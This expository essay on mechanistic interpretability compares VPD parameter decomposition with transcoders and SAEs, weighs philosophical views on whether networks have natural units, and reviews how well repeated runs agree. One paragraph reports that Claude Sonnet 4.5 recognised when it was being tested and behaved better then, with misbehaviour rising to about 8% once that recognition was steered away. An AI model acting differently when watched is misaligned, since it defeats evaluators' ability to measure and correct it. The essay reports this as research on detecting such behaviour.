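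The fourth row is the most relevant to explanation because it gives the result of keeping only the parts that VPD marks as needed on each token. That version predicts text about as well as the original did an eighth of the way through training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that they could easily have improved this figure by training for it, but that a good score would then not show that the subcomponents were faithful to the model. For comparison, they cite an SAE with 16 million latents that recovered 10% on the same measure when it replaced the activations of one layer of GPT-4. VPD's figures look good beside that, since it replaces every layer at once, but the measure depends on how efficiently each model was trained, and the two models are very different.

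The adversarial tests are less encouraging. The researchers gave a fresh adversary between 20 and 320 steps to find damaging removals. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. The last two values are far worse than the score of a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability, which would be at most about 10.8.

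The adversary could remove only what VPD had marked as unneeded, and it had to use the same settings across a batch of 128 sequences. Bushnaq and colleagues added the second limit so that an attack would have to exploit systematic faults instead of noise in a single input. They acknowledge that the decomposition isn't robust to these attacks, but expect that it could be made much more robust. VPD satisfies the fourth part of the definition for typical removals and weak attacks, but not for strong attacks.

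Even a decomposition without these faults would leave the larger question open. Bushnaq and colleagues regard accurate reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for finding a network's mechanisms, and they say one must first accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. The results give some support to the weaker claim that the model uses different weights for different inputs. If its computation had no separable parts, we would expect most subcomponents to matter on most tokens, but only about one in fifty does. The results don't show that VPD's way of dividing the weights is the only one (the evidence from repeated runs comes later), and nobody has a list of the model's true mechanisms to compare with the 10,000 that VPD found.

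The method also has trouble with parts that are always in use. A commenter on the LessWrong post *linkpost interpreting language model parameters* argues that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if every token in every prompt used all of them. VPD separates two parts by using inputs that require one but not the other, and there would be no such inputs in this case. The pair of subcomponents behind attention to the previous token is a less extreme example, since the model needs both on nearly every token. A query matrix with several functions that are always in use might appear to have only one.

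### How VPD compares with transcoders

Transcoders are a natural comparison because they are also meant to describe what a layer does, although they replace the layer with a new network instead of dividing its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues trained two kinds on the same language model. A per-layer transcoder imitates one MLP block, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. The researchers replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders at once and measured how much worse the model's predictions became.

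With the usual training methods, VPD did less damage than either kind of transcoder for a given number of active parts. No way of counting those parts is obviously fair, because a single cross-layer latent affects several layers while an MLP block contains two weight matrices. But VPD did less damage under all three counting methods tested, including the total number of active parameters.

That comparison also favoured VPD because VPD learns to preserve the model's final output, whereas transcoders normally learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained transcoders to preserve the final output as well, VPD lost its overall lead. With 16 latents active per layer, the best per-layer transcoders raised the prediction loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

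These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained for, however. One group received the original model's activations at every layer. Another received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in prediction loss when the researchers tested each group under both conditions:

| | Tested on original activations | Tested with earlier errors |
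|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained with earlier errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. A replacement that matched what each MLP block computes should work in both settings. The transcoders trained with earlier errors seem to have learned to correct those errors, which helps prediction but isn't something the original layer does. Transcoders trained one layer at a time were more stable, but still raised the loss by 0.56 to 0.99 with all four in place, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 with only one.

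VPD's stability counts in its favour, but there are two explanations for it. Its subcomponents are pieces of the original weights and use the original nonlinearities, so they are less able to introduce a new computation. VPD is also trained with a wide range of partial removals, some of which resemble the test conditions. A transcoder trained under equally varied conditions might be more stable too, and would be a fairer comparison.

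VPD's parts are not clearly easier to interpret than those found by other methods. In one test, a language model saw several passages that activated a part and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents, and better than latents trained to preserve the final output. They scored this well only when the researchers ignored causal importances below 0.1. The researchers justify this cutoff by noting that the model performs almost as well when subcomponents are removed wherever their importance falls below it.

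### Larger models and later work

In a May 2026 post, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), the VPD team described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". But *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, from July 2026, still describes the four-layer model as the largest anyone had fully decomposed, and says that decomposing the largest language models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude. Sharkey is an author of both this paper and the VPD paper, so this paper is not an independent replication.

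It saves some computation by decomposing only what a network uses on chosen inputs. On those inputs, the subcomponents have to reproduce the network's output while an adversary removes the leftover $\Delta$. On a second stream of ordinary text, $\Delta$ always stays in place and can hold everything else the network does. The second stream matters because text about a narrow topic uses only some directions in each weight matrix. Without it, the subcomponents could take any values along the other directions, and removing them could damage the network's behavior on other text.

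The researchers used this method on the four-layer model to find the parts that handle CSS, the code that controls the appearance of web pages. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model that kept only these subcomponents still predicted CSS fairly well, with a divergence of about 0.6 from the original, but the divergence was 2 or more on every other language they tried. They found preliminary signs that some redundant mechanisms were missing, as in the copying network.

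The method was also applied to a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, but only for two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". Programmers nearly always complete these with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the completions. This shows that it can isolate a small piece of a larger model's behaviour, though short memorised phrases are among the easiest things to isolate.

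The hackathon project *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* used the published decomposition of the four-layer model to train the model further by adjusting selected subcomponents. Results improved when the project switched to a single subcomponent whose label mentioned only German. This is some evidence that the subcomponent has a real role in the model, but the project relied on the original decomposition and didn't test whether another team would find the same parts.

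The researchers also decomposed the four-layer model specifically for the two Python prompts, which tests more directly whether the parts are fixed. This targeted method found 77 subcomponents, whereas the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Some of the difference arises because the method may merge two subcomponents if they are always active together, and in the same proportion, on the chosen text. Other text could show that they are separate. The targeted parts can still describe how the model handles those prompts, but their number and boundaries depend heavily on which other inputs the decomposition has to cover.

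## The view that every decomposition is the analyst's choice

The two decompositions of the Python prompts differed because the researchers chose different text for each to cover. The other views involve similar choices. An analyst has to set an SAE's dictionary size and sparsity penalty, and someone who starts from neurons has to decide whether to study one neuron, a group or the direction the group writes along.

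On the view that no units are privileged, better methods won't remove these choices. The network determines what happens when someone runs or alters it, but the person who wants an explanation decides how to divide it into parts. A defender of this view can still say that some decompositions are better than others, but only relative to a purpose or criterion, and reasonable people can have different ones. Philosophers and researchers have reached this view in several ways, and some versions give facts about the network a much larger role than others.

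### Can any system be read as running any computation?

The most radical version of this view comes from a debate about minds. Many people held that to have a mind is to run the right computation. In an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this can't be right, because every ordinary physical system runs every computation of a certain kind. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) sets out the argument and replies to it.

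A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Suppose that one alternates between states A and B. Now take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it. Let $s_1$ stand for all the physical states the rock passes through in the first minute, $s_2$ for those in the second, and so on up to $s_7$. Then define

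$$
a=s_1\ \text{or}\ s_3\ \text{or}\ s_5\ \text{or}\ s_7,\qquad b=s_2\ \text{or}\ s_4\ \text{or}\ s_6
$$

Over the seven minutes, the rock goes through the states a, b, a, b, a, b, a. If a stands for A and b for B, the rock has run the machine. The same method works for any other automaton that takes no input.

Chalmers objects that running a computation involves more than passing through the right sequence once. Whenever the system is in a state that stands for A, it must move to one that stands for B, however it got there. The rock doesn't meet this condition, because slightly different surroundings could have put it in a different state. The machine may also have rules it didn't use on this occasion, such as one that takes C to D, and nothing in Putnam's construction makes the rock follow them.

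But Chalmers then shows that much of the argument works with a small change. If the rock contains a clock, which reliably steps through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever it is set, it satisfies all these conditions for every automaton without inputs. Adding inputs makes the conditions harder to meet, but a system that has a dial and records all its inputs still runs every automaton with the same input-output behaviour as its own. For example, a machine that always outputs zero, once given a record and a dial, counts as running a machine that checks whether each input is prime and then outputs zero regardless.

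A neural network is uncomfortably similar to this case. Different prompts nearly always produce different activations, so the full list of activations can serve as the record. An analyst who treated that list as one undivided state could match a language model to almost any algorithm that gives the same answers. A later section covers a formal result of this kind.

Chalmers's solution is to require that the state of a computation be divided into components, each tied to its own region of the physical system, with rules for how each component depends on the others. The physical system must follow these rules for every combination of component values, including combinations that never occur. In a system built to fake a three-component machine, each component would have to record the history of all three, so it would triple in size at every step. After 100 steps it would be about $5\times10^{47}$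 times as large. Chalmers admits that an impossibly large system could still pass, and he leaves open what further condition would exclude it.

The lookup table from the last section fails similarly, because its parts worked one at a time but not in combination. Bushnaq and colleagues require that removing any combination of unneeded parts leave the output intact, which is the kind of fact Chalmers says a real computation needs.

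Chalmers's condition that each component occupy its own region fits neural networks badly, however, because features in superposition share neurons and subcomponents of a weight matrix share its entries. Chalmers suspects that the condition is too strict, since ordinary computers move a stored value from place to place in memory. But he also shows that without some requirement of independence, dividing a system into components adds nothing, and the system can again be mapped onto almost any computation. Anyone who proposes overlapping parts therefore needs another way to show that the parts are separate, such as removing them in combination.

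In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues for a weaker result than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system goes through the sequence of states that an automaton would go through while running a particular program. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that such a sequence is enough for a mind, which Chalmers does not. For interpretability, the result is mostly a warning about data, because recorded activations also show only what happened on certain occasions. An account that fits them may reveal little about what the network would do on others.

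### What survives of the argument

The philosopher John Searle drew a broader conclusion from a similar example. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), he claims that the wall behind him is running the word processor Wordstar, because some pattern of molecular movement in it has the same structure as the program. He accepts that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. But he still concludes that nothing is a 0 or a 1 by its physics alone, and that someone has to treat a voltage, or the position of a lever, as a symbol.

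Even if Searle is right, his argument matters less for neural networks than for brains. The engineers who build a network decide which voltages count as which numbers, and everyone who studies the network starts from the same numbers. Analysts disagree about how to divide the function those numbers define, and Searle's argument doesn't show that this division is arbitrary.

In his reply to Searle, Chalmers argues that whether a system fits a given computational description is an objective matter. But he concedes that most systems fit more than one, and that which description people use may depend on their purposes. He expects the brain, for instance, to run many different automata, depending on the part and the level of detail under study. So his argument defeats the claim that any system fits any description. It doesn't establish that a network has a single correct description, which a defender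 of natural units has to show separately.

### Mechanisms for a purpose

Philosophers of biology have a more moderate version of the view. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, builds on Robert Cummins's earlier analysis, in which a part's function is whatever capacity of the part helps explain some capacity of the larger system. What counts as a function, and so which parts belong to a mechanism, then depends on which capacity someone wants to explain. For example, an explanation of how blood circulates would include the heart's pumping and the valves' effect on blood flow, while an explanation of what a doctor hears through a stethoscope would include the heart's thumping and the sound the valves make when they close. Craver calls his position perspectivalist in *Functions and Mechanisms*, a chapter on explanation in neuroscience.

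This doesn't make the answers subjective. Suppose a small network has three neurons and two outputs:

$$
y=\mathrm{ReLU}(a)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(c)
$$

The mechanism for $y$ consists of the first two neurons, and the mechanism for $z$ consists of the last two. An analyst can choose which output to explain, but removing the third neuron never changes $y$, so including it in the mechanism for $y$ would be wrong whatever the analyst's interests.

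The two mechanisms overlap without either containing the other. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* describes a similar case in the brain, where the mechanism behind ephaptic coupling, in which neurons affect each other through electric fields, partly overlaps with the more familiar mechanism for signalling at synapses. The paper argues that Craver can't treat functions as perspectival and also hold that mechanisms form a real hierarchy of levels, because the levels are defined by the functions. If that is right, an analyst shouldn't expect a network's small mechanisms to nest inside larger ones that are the same for every purpose.

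Still, both mechanisms in the example use the same three neurons. A perspectivalist about mechanisms could accept those neurons as natural units and say that only their grouping depends on the question. The position challenges natural units when the units also change with the question. If we remove the ReLUs, $y$ depends only on how far the activations lie along the direction (1,1,0), and $z$ only on how far they lie along (0,1,1). These directions are 60 degrees apart, and neither aligns with a single neuron. An analyst studying $y$ would have no reason to pick out the second direction.

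Some philosophers object that this account of functions is too permissive, because it allows almost any effect that interests a researcher to have a mechanism. For example, in the study of a muscle disease, causing paralysis could count as the function of a healthy receptor. This is a problem for biologists, who want to distinguish what an organ is for from what it happens to do, but it is less of a problem for neural network researchers, who may want to find the mechanism of a failure as much as that of a success.

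*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) builds a stricter test on this idea. The paper notes that explanations can coexist when they answer different questions or simplify in different ways, for instance by describing a system at different levels of abstraction. It therefore fixes the goal and the manner of simplification and looks for explanations that still conflict. Perspectivalism alone gives no reason to expect such conflicts. If they exist (a later section describes the search), differing interests can't fully explain them.

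### Choosing units by what they are good for

The pragmatic version starts from practice. Leask and colleagues advised analysts to pick the dictionary size that suits the task, and called that choice subjective. Alternatively, they suggested looking for canonical units by some other method. Two of the co-authors have come to represent these options. Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind turned away from the search for a complete account, while Lee Sharkey has worked on splitting the weights.

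*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the Google DeepMind team published in late 2025, explains the change. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and judged its progress by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. It later considered this a mistake. Perfect reconstruction would have been fantastic but seemed unrealistic, and nobody knew how reducing the error without eliminating it affected an SAE's usefulness.

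The team learned more from tests with a practical goal. It had predicted, for example, that a classifier built from a few SAE latents would handle unfamiliar data better because it would be easier to interpret, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as representations of whether a model has learned any facts about a person or place.

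The post's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model seemed to misbehave 0% of the time, but it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, a technique called steering, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The team had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

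Google DeepMind concludes that researchers should judge even ambitious reverse engineering by how much it helps with tasks, "not approximation error". The team doesn't conclude that natural units are a myth. It says it can't rule out success for more ambitious goals, and presents them as one bet among several. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, likewise presents the change as a way to direct research towards concrete safety problems. Someone could agree with this view of how to spend research time and still believe that every network has natural units, but that they take too much work to find.

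Task results are also weaker evidence about units than they may look. Lindsey's team knew which concept it wanted and could write prompts that differed in that concept, while an SAE is trained without information about how people will use its directions. A method with that advantage can do better on the task whether or not the SAE's latents are the network's units. Nor does a decomposition's usefulness show that it has found the network's units. Someone who wants to monitor inputs along the diagonals will find the diagonal split of the identity matrix useful even if the network was trained only on inputs along the axes.

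Other researchers doubt that usefulness is a good guide even to research priorities. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting, before inventing their theories, how those theories would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* describes ambitious interpretability as a slow bet that understanding will prove useful in ways nobody can specify in advance, and objects to judging the field's tools by a chosen downstream metric. If natural units would mainly help with problems nobody has met yet, tests on current tasks could easily miss their value.

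### Several real patterns in the same data

Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay "Real Patterns" offers a position between these views and the belief in one correct answer. Dennett argued that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description of the data shorter than a list of every item, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern.

Suppose an image has 900 dots, each black or white, so that a complete list takes 900 bits. Someone says that it shows vertical bars, but a share $p$ of the dots are wrong. The description then has to state the rule and correct the exceptions, which takes about

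$$
900\,\big(-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\big)
$$

bits on top of the rule. If 10% of the dots are wrong, the corrections take 422 bits. With a rule of 20 bits the total is 442, less than half the original, so the bars are real. If half the dots are wrong, the corrections alone take 900 bits and the bars are only in the observer's imagination.

A second person might see a more complicated pattern in the same image. Their rule is longer, at 267 bits, but fewer dots break it (3%), so the corrections take only 175 bits and the total is again 442. Dennett thought that in such a case both patterns could be real, with no deeper fact that makes one of them the true pattern. He was mainly interested in whether people really have the beliefs that others attribute to them, but his argument is quite general.

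When inputs to the 2×2 identity matrix are spread round a circle and vary in length, neither the axis split nor the diagonal split is a real pattern by this test, because each needs two numbers to describe an input, as many as the input itself has. When the inputs lie along the axes, the axis split passes, because it needs only one number and a note of which axis it belongs to. An analyst can still choose between real patterns, but the inputs determine which splits are real patterns.

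The position has a weakness of its own, because the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A language with a short word for diagonal bars would favour diagonal bars. This matters less with enough data, since each word has to be defined only once, but the choice of language can still change which of two close candidates has the shorter description. The result also depends on what is being described. A short description of the activations can rely on patterns in the text that the network never uses, as in the Apollo group's example of the curve. (A later section discusses SAEs trained to minimise description length.)

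### The claim that networks contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) answer this view most directly in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that a network which has learned to handle new data already contains an explanation of its own behaviour in the structure of its computation. They call the ideal version of this explanation the ur-explanation. Its basic variables are features, which they compare to subatomic particles because researchers can't see them directly and have to posit them, then test whether they are there. They don't assume that features are directions of the kind an SAE looks for.

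On their definition, an analyst's explanation is faithful if the intermediate values it gives at each layer closely match the network's own activations, which is stricter than requiring only the right output. They also adopt three conditions for saying that activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about it, the network must use that information, and it must be possible to make the network misrepresent the property by transplanting activations from another input. SAE latents in a random network might satisfy the first condition, but the network has learned no task in which it could use them.

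An appendix to the longer version of *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* adapts the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism to support the view that there is an ur-explanation to find. Successful theories predict new observations, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Neural networks also make accurate predictions about new data, so their internal structure probably corresponds to something in the world. The appendix then applies the same argument to an analyst's explanation of a network. If the explanation accurately predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are real representations, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

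The appendix ends with the claim that ur-explanations are unique, but the argument doesn't establish this. Accurate prediction may be good evidence that an explanation describes something real, but two different explanations could both do that. The axis and diagonal splits of the identity matrix produce exactly the same activations, so they are equally faithful by the definition above. The second use of the argument is also risky in practice. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, SAEs that reconstructed the activations about equally well differed greatly in how many of the true directions they found. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that none of these SAEs reconstructed the activations well enough, but then it is unclear how many explanations of real language models would qualify.

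Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism is more modest than the word "unique" suggests. They grant that the best explanation for a person depends on that person's existing concepts and goals. Someone who needs a guarantee about a model's behaviour will want more precision than someone who wants to steer it roughly. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that one can only interpret a network "at a given scale of precision", and add that the analyst also has to choose how to measure precision. They also say that no general method could find explanations that are best for all purposes. So the network may have one ur-explanation while different analysts rightly give different accounts of it. This doesn't establish that there are natural units any competent analyst would recover, unless those accounts turn out to have the same parts.

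### What each position predicts

These positions can sound like differences of attitude, but most of them lead to different expectations about experiments.

| Position | What experiments should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Radical (Putnam) | An arbitrary account that fits past data does as well as any other on new interventions | Some accounts keep passing new interventions while arbitrary ones fail |
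| Perspectival (Craver) | Analysts agree on the parts behind one behaviour, but the parts change with the behaviour | The same parts explain many unrelated behaviours |
| Pragmatic | The best decomposition changes with the task | One decomposition does best even on tasks it wasn't designed for |
| Several real patterns (Dennett) | Different decompositions are each stable, and trade simplicity against accuracy | One decomposition is both much simpler and more accurate than its rivals |
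| Realist (Ayonrinde and Jaburi) | Methods with different assumptions converge as they improve | Incompatible explanations remain equally accurate at every layer |

The second row covers the stronger form of perspectivalism, which challenges natural units. The milder form allows the same parts to appear in different mechanisms. In the third row, pragmatism is a claim about networks, which goes further than Google DeepMind does.

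The radical version of this view is hard to test because its defender can always choose a new way to match the network's states to those in an account after seeing a result. The analyst therefore has to fix the match before the experiment. An arbitrary account would then be very unlikely to predict correctly what happens when someone removes a part of the network for the first time.

Repeated runs of one method do little to distinguish the remaining positions, because they keep the inputs, the criterion and usually the settings the same, and all four positions allow for agreement under those conditions. Changing the behaviour under study is a better test of perspectivalism, and changing the settings is a better test of Dennett's position. The difference between the two decompositions of the Python prompts is early evidence for perspectivalism, though merged parts may explain some of that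 difference.

Agreement between methods would be the best evidence for realism, provided the methods are different enough. SAEs, transcoders and VPD all reward using few parts at a time, so if they found the same units, the cause could be this shared reward for sparsity and not the network. The evidence would be stronger if a method that doesn't reward sparsity, such as rotating the activations to find independent subspaces, also found those units.

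## Do repeated runs find the same parts in the same network?

Methods such as SAEs and VPD start from random numbers set by a value called the seed. To see whether repeated runs agree, researchers keep the network, data and settings fixed and change only the seed.

The runs being compared need different seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, report that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think another team's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers in that collection probably depended on the shared seed.

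### Scoring the agreement

The parts come out in no particular order, so an analyst first has to match them. The simplest way is to take each part from one run, find the most similar part in the other run, and average the similarities. This is the mean max cosine similarity:

$$
\mathrm{MMCS}(A,B)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_j\ \frac{a_i\cdot b_j}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_j\|}
$$

Suppose that one run finds the directions $a_1=(1,0,0)$, $a_2=(0,1,0)$ and $a_3=(0,0,1)$, and another finds $b_1=(1,0,0)$, $b_2=(0.8,0.6,0)$ and $b_3=(0.6,0.8,0)$. Their cosine similarities are:

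| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.6. If we start from the second run instead, the best matches are 1, 0.8 and 0.8, and the average is 0.87. The second average is higher because $b_1$ and $b_2$ can both match $a_1$, so it doesn't drop when the second run misses $a_3$.

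*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) averages the scores from both starting points, which would give 0.73 here. Another solution is to match the parts one-to-one, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as high as possible, which gives 0.6. Paulo and Belrose prefer one-to-one matching, but found that it made little difference in practice.

An average score also doesn't show how matches vary across parts. An average of 0.8 could mean that every part has a fairly close match, or that four-fifths of the parts have a perfect match and the rest have none. So researchers often count the parts whose best match is above a threshold, usually 0.7.

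Even unrelated parts score above zero, because each one is matched to the most similar of many candidates. For $N$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, the best match scores roughly $\sqrt{2\ln N/d}$, or about 0.14 for 1,600 directions in 768 dimensions.

### How many SAE latents recur?

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP block of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. They counted a latent as shared only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the other SAE with a similarity of at least 0.7, and 42% of the latents met this test. For SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

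Many of the unmatched latents looked meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automated test. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. So one run can miss latents that another run finds in the same network.

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima (solutions that no small change would improve). They conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of what the model uses. Longer training increased the overlap between runs, while larger dictionaries reduced it.

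Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic and argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a goal and report it routinely. Otherwise, someone who has spent weeks labelling the latents of one SAE may have to start again with the next. They also point out that nobody can claim to have found canonical units without this consistency.

The score is the average similarity after one-to-one matching. On artificial data built from 16 known directions in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs with the correct size and sparsity recovered the directions with a score of 0.97, versus 0.63 for ordinary ReLU SAEs. On Pythia 160M, TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents reached an average similarity of 0.80 across three runs.

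That 0.80 is close to a best case, because Song and colleagues tried many settings and picked the ones with the highest agreement. It doesn't contradict the 42%, since the two studies used different dictionary sizes, and one averaged similarities while the other counted latents above a strict threshold. Song and colleagues also found that latents with similar directions tend to have similar meanings. They had a language model rate the similarity of matched latents' explanations from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the pairs with the lowest cosines averaged 1.7. Common latents were much more consistent across runs than rare ones.

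In the largest of these studies, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent in one SAE had a match of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other 95. Of these latents, 52% were stable, with a match in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, with a match in at most 5%. More training helped at first, but about 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

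These studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most consistent. Song and colleagues favour TopK, while Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs agreed more across runs. Gerasimov and colleagues also found ReLU SAEs more consistent, with 81% of latents stable and only 0.3% unstable. However, these SAEs explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK SAEs of similar sparsity. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, which lowered their average. The ranking may therefore depend on how well each team tuned its SAEs and on what it counted.

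Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents collapsed, although automated explanations of the latents could still score well. Stability is therefore a more useful check than the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues examined. The collapse suggests that the stable latents depend on something the network learned, not only on patterns in the text.

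Stable latents also matter more to the model's predictions. Removing a set of stable latents did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to compensate for unstable latents firing less often. Unstable latents tended to respond to superficial features of the text, such as particular letter strings. Barez and colleagues describe a similar pattern, in which frequent and clear features tend to recur while rare or context-specific ones vary.

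Gerasimov and colleagues then built new SAEs from the latents that recurred most often across runs. After brief retraining, the new SAEs explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. But retraining made some of the latents less reproducible, which suggests that the less stable directions help with reconstruction.

### The same region, divided differently

An unstable latent may be one of several ways to describe something that every run finds. To show how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. They drew 80 from the whole space and confined the other 20 to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs found similar regions but divided them differently, as could happen with the identity matrix and circular inputs.

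GPT-2 showed signs of the same thing. The main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also described another run's unstable latents well. If this usually explains the instability, the natural unit might be the whole region, and the individual directions within it would be chosen for convenience.

In GPT-2, though, the region that the unstable latents occupy covers about 60% of the available dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, compared with 80% for stable ones. A random region of that size would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical vector, so some overlap is unsurprising. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their toy example shows a possible cause and doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

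### Runs of VPD agree less

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD runs with different seeds on their four-layer language model, and did the same for transcoders.

| Parts compared | Mean max cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, output directions ($U$) | 0.48 |
| VPD, input directions ($V$) | 0.52 |
| VPD, whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, components assembled from subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, local training | 0.81 |
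| Cross-layer transcoders, local training | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, end-to-end training | 0.35 |
| Untrained VPD, output directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, input directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.01 |

Local training targets each layer's activations, and end-to-end training targets the model's final output.

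The score for whole subcomponents is low partly because a rank-one matrix has to match on both sides at once:

$$
\cos(uv^\top,\,u'v'^\top)=\cos(u,u')\,\cos(v,v')
$$

Two subcomponents with a similarity of 0.7 on each side score only 0.49 as a whole, so comparing VPD's 0.28 with the transcoders' 0.81 would be unfair if the 0.81 is for a single direction per latent. The scores for $U$ and $V$ are a better comparison. They are well above the untrained baseline, so the runs have something in common, but well below 0.81.

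The product of the average scores for $U$ and $V$ is about 0.25, slightly less than the 0.28 for whole subcomponents. This is a hint that some subcomponents match well on both $U$ and $V$ and others on neither, but the averages alone aren't enough to confirm it.

Mechanisms of rank two or more could explain some of the disagreement, because VPD has to split them into rank-one pieces and can do so in many ways. But this can't be the whole explanation if the mechanisms are as simple as the 2×2 identity matrix. Its axis and diagonal splits differ as much as two perpendicular splits can, yet their parts have a similarity of 0.71 on each side and 0.5 as a whole, which is higher than VPD's averages. Assembling subcomponents into larger components should remove this kind of disagreement, but it raised the score only from 0.28 to 0.32. The assembly procedure makes some random choices, so it may also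 have added disagreement.

Per-layer transcoders on the same model scored 0.81 when trained locally and 0.44 when trained end to end, which shows how much the training goal matters. Local training requires them to reproduce everything in a layer's activations, including what Bushnaq and colleagues call "superposition noise", which doesn't affect the model's performance. A transcoder trained end to end can ignore that noise or replace it with something else. More detailed targets leave less room for runs to differ, so the higher score doesn't show that locally trained transcoders are closer to the network's mechanisms.

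VPD also trains on the final output, and its scores for $U$ and $V$ are slightly higher than those of the end-to-end transcoders. But this training goal may not fully explain why its runs disagree. When Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty for errors in the internal activations, the error fell only from 0.41 to 0.33. VPD had reproduced those activations almost as well without the penalty as with it, and its parts still varied from run to run.

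### Giving VPD more room

Another test of a decomposition's stability is to change the number of parts available. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with roughly 19,000 to 156,000 subcomponents, from half to four times as many as in their main decomposition. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, counting those needed at least once per million tokens, and accuracy and sparsity barely changed. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

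The difference makes sense given how VPD is trained. A transcoder can replace a general latent with several narrow ones, each for a particular kind of text. But in VPD, narrow pieces like these would fail under masking, as the lookup table did.

A steady count is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep dividing mechanisms just because it has spare capacity, but the parts could still differ between runs. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix divides into two rank-one parts at any angle we choose, and different angles can give different parts. The count isn't entirely fixed either. The main decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, which differs from the count in the sweep run with the same capacity. Training settings or the rule for counting a subcomponent as used might explain the difference.

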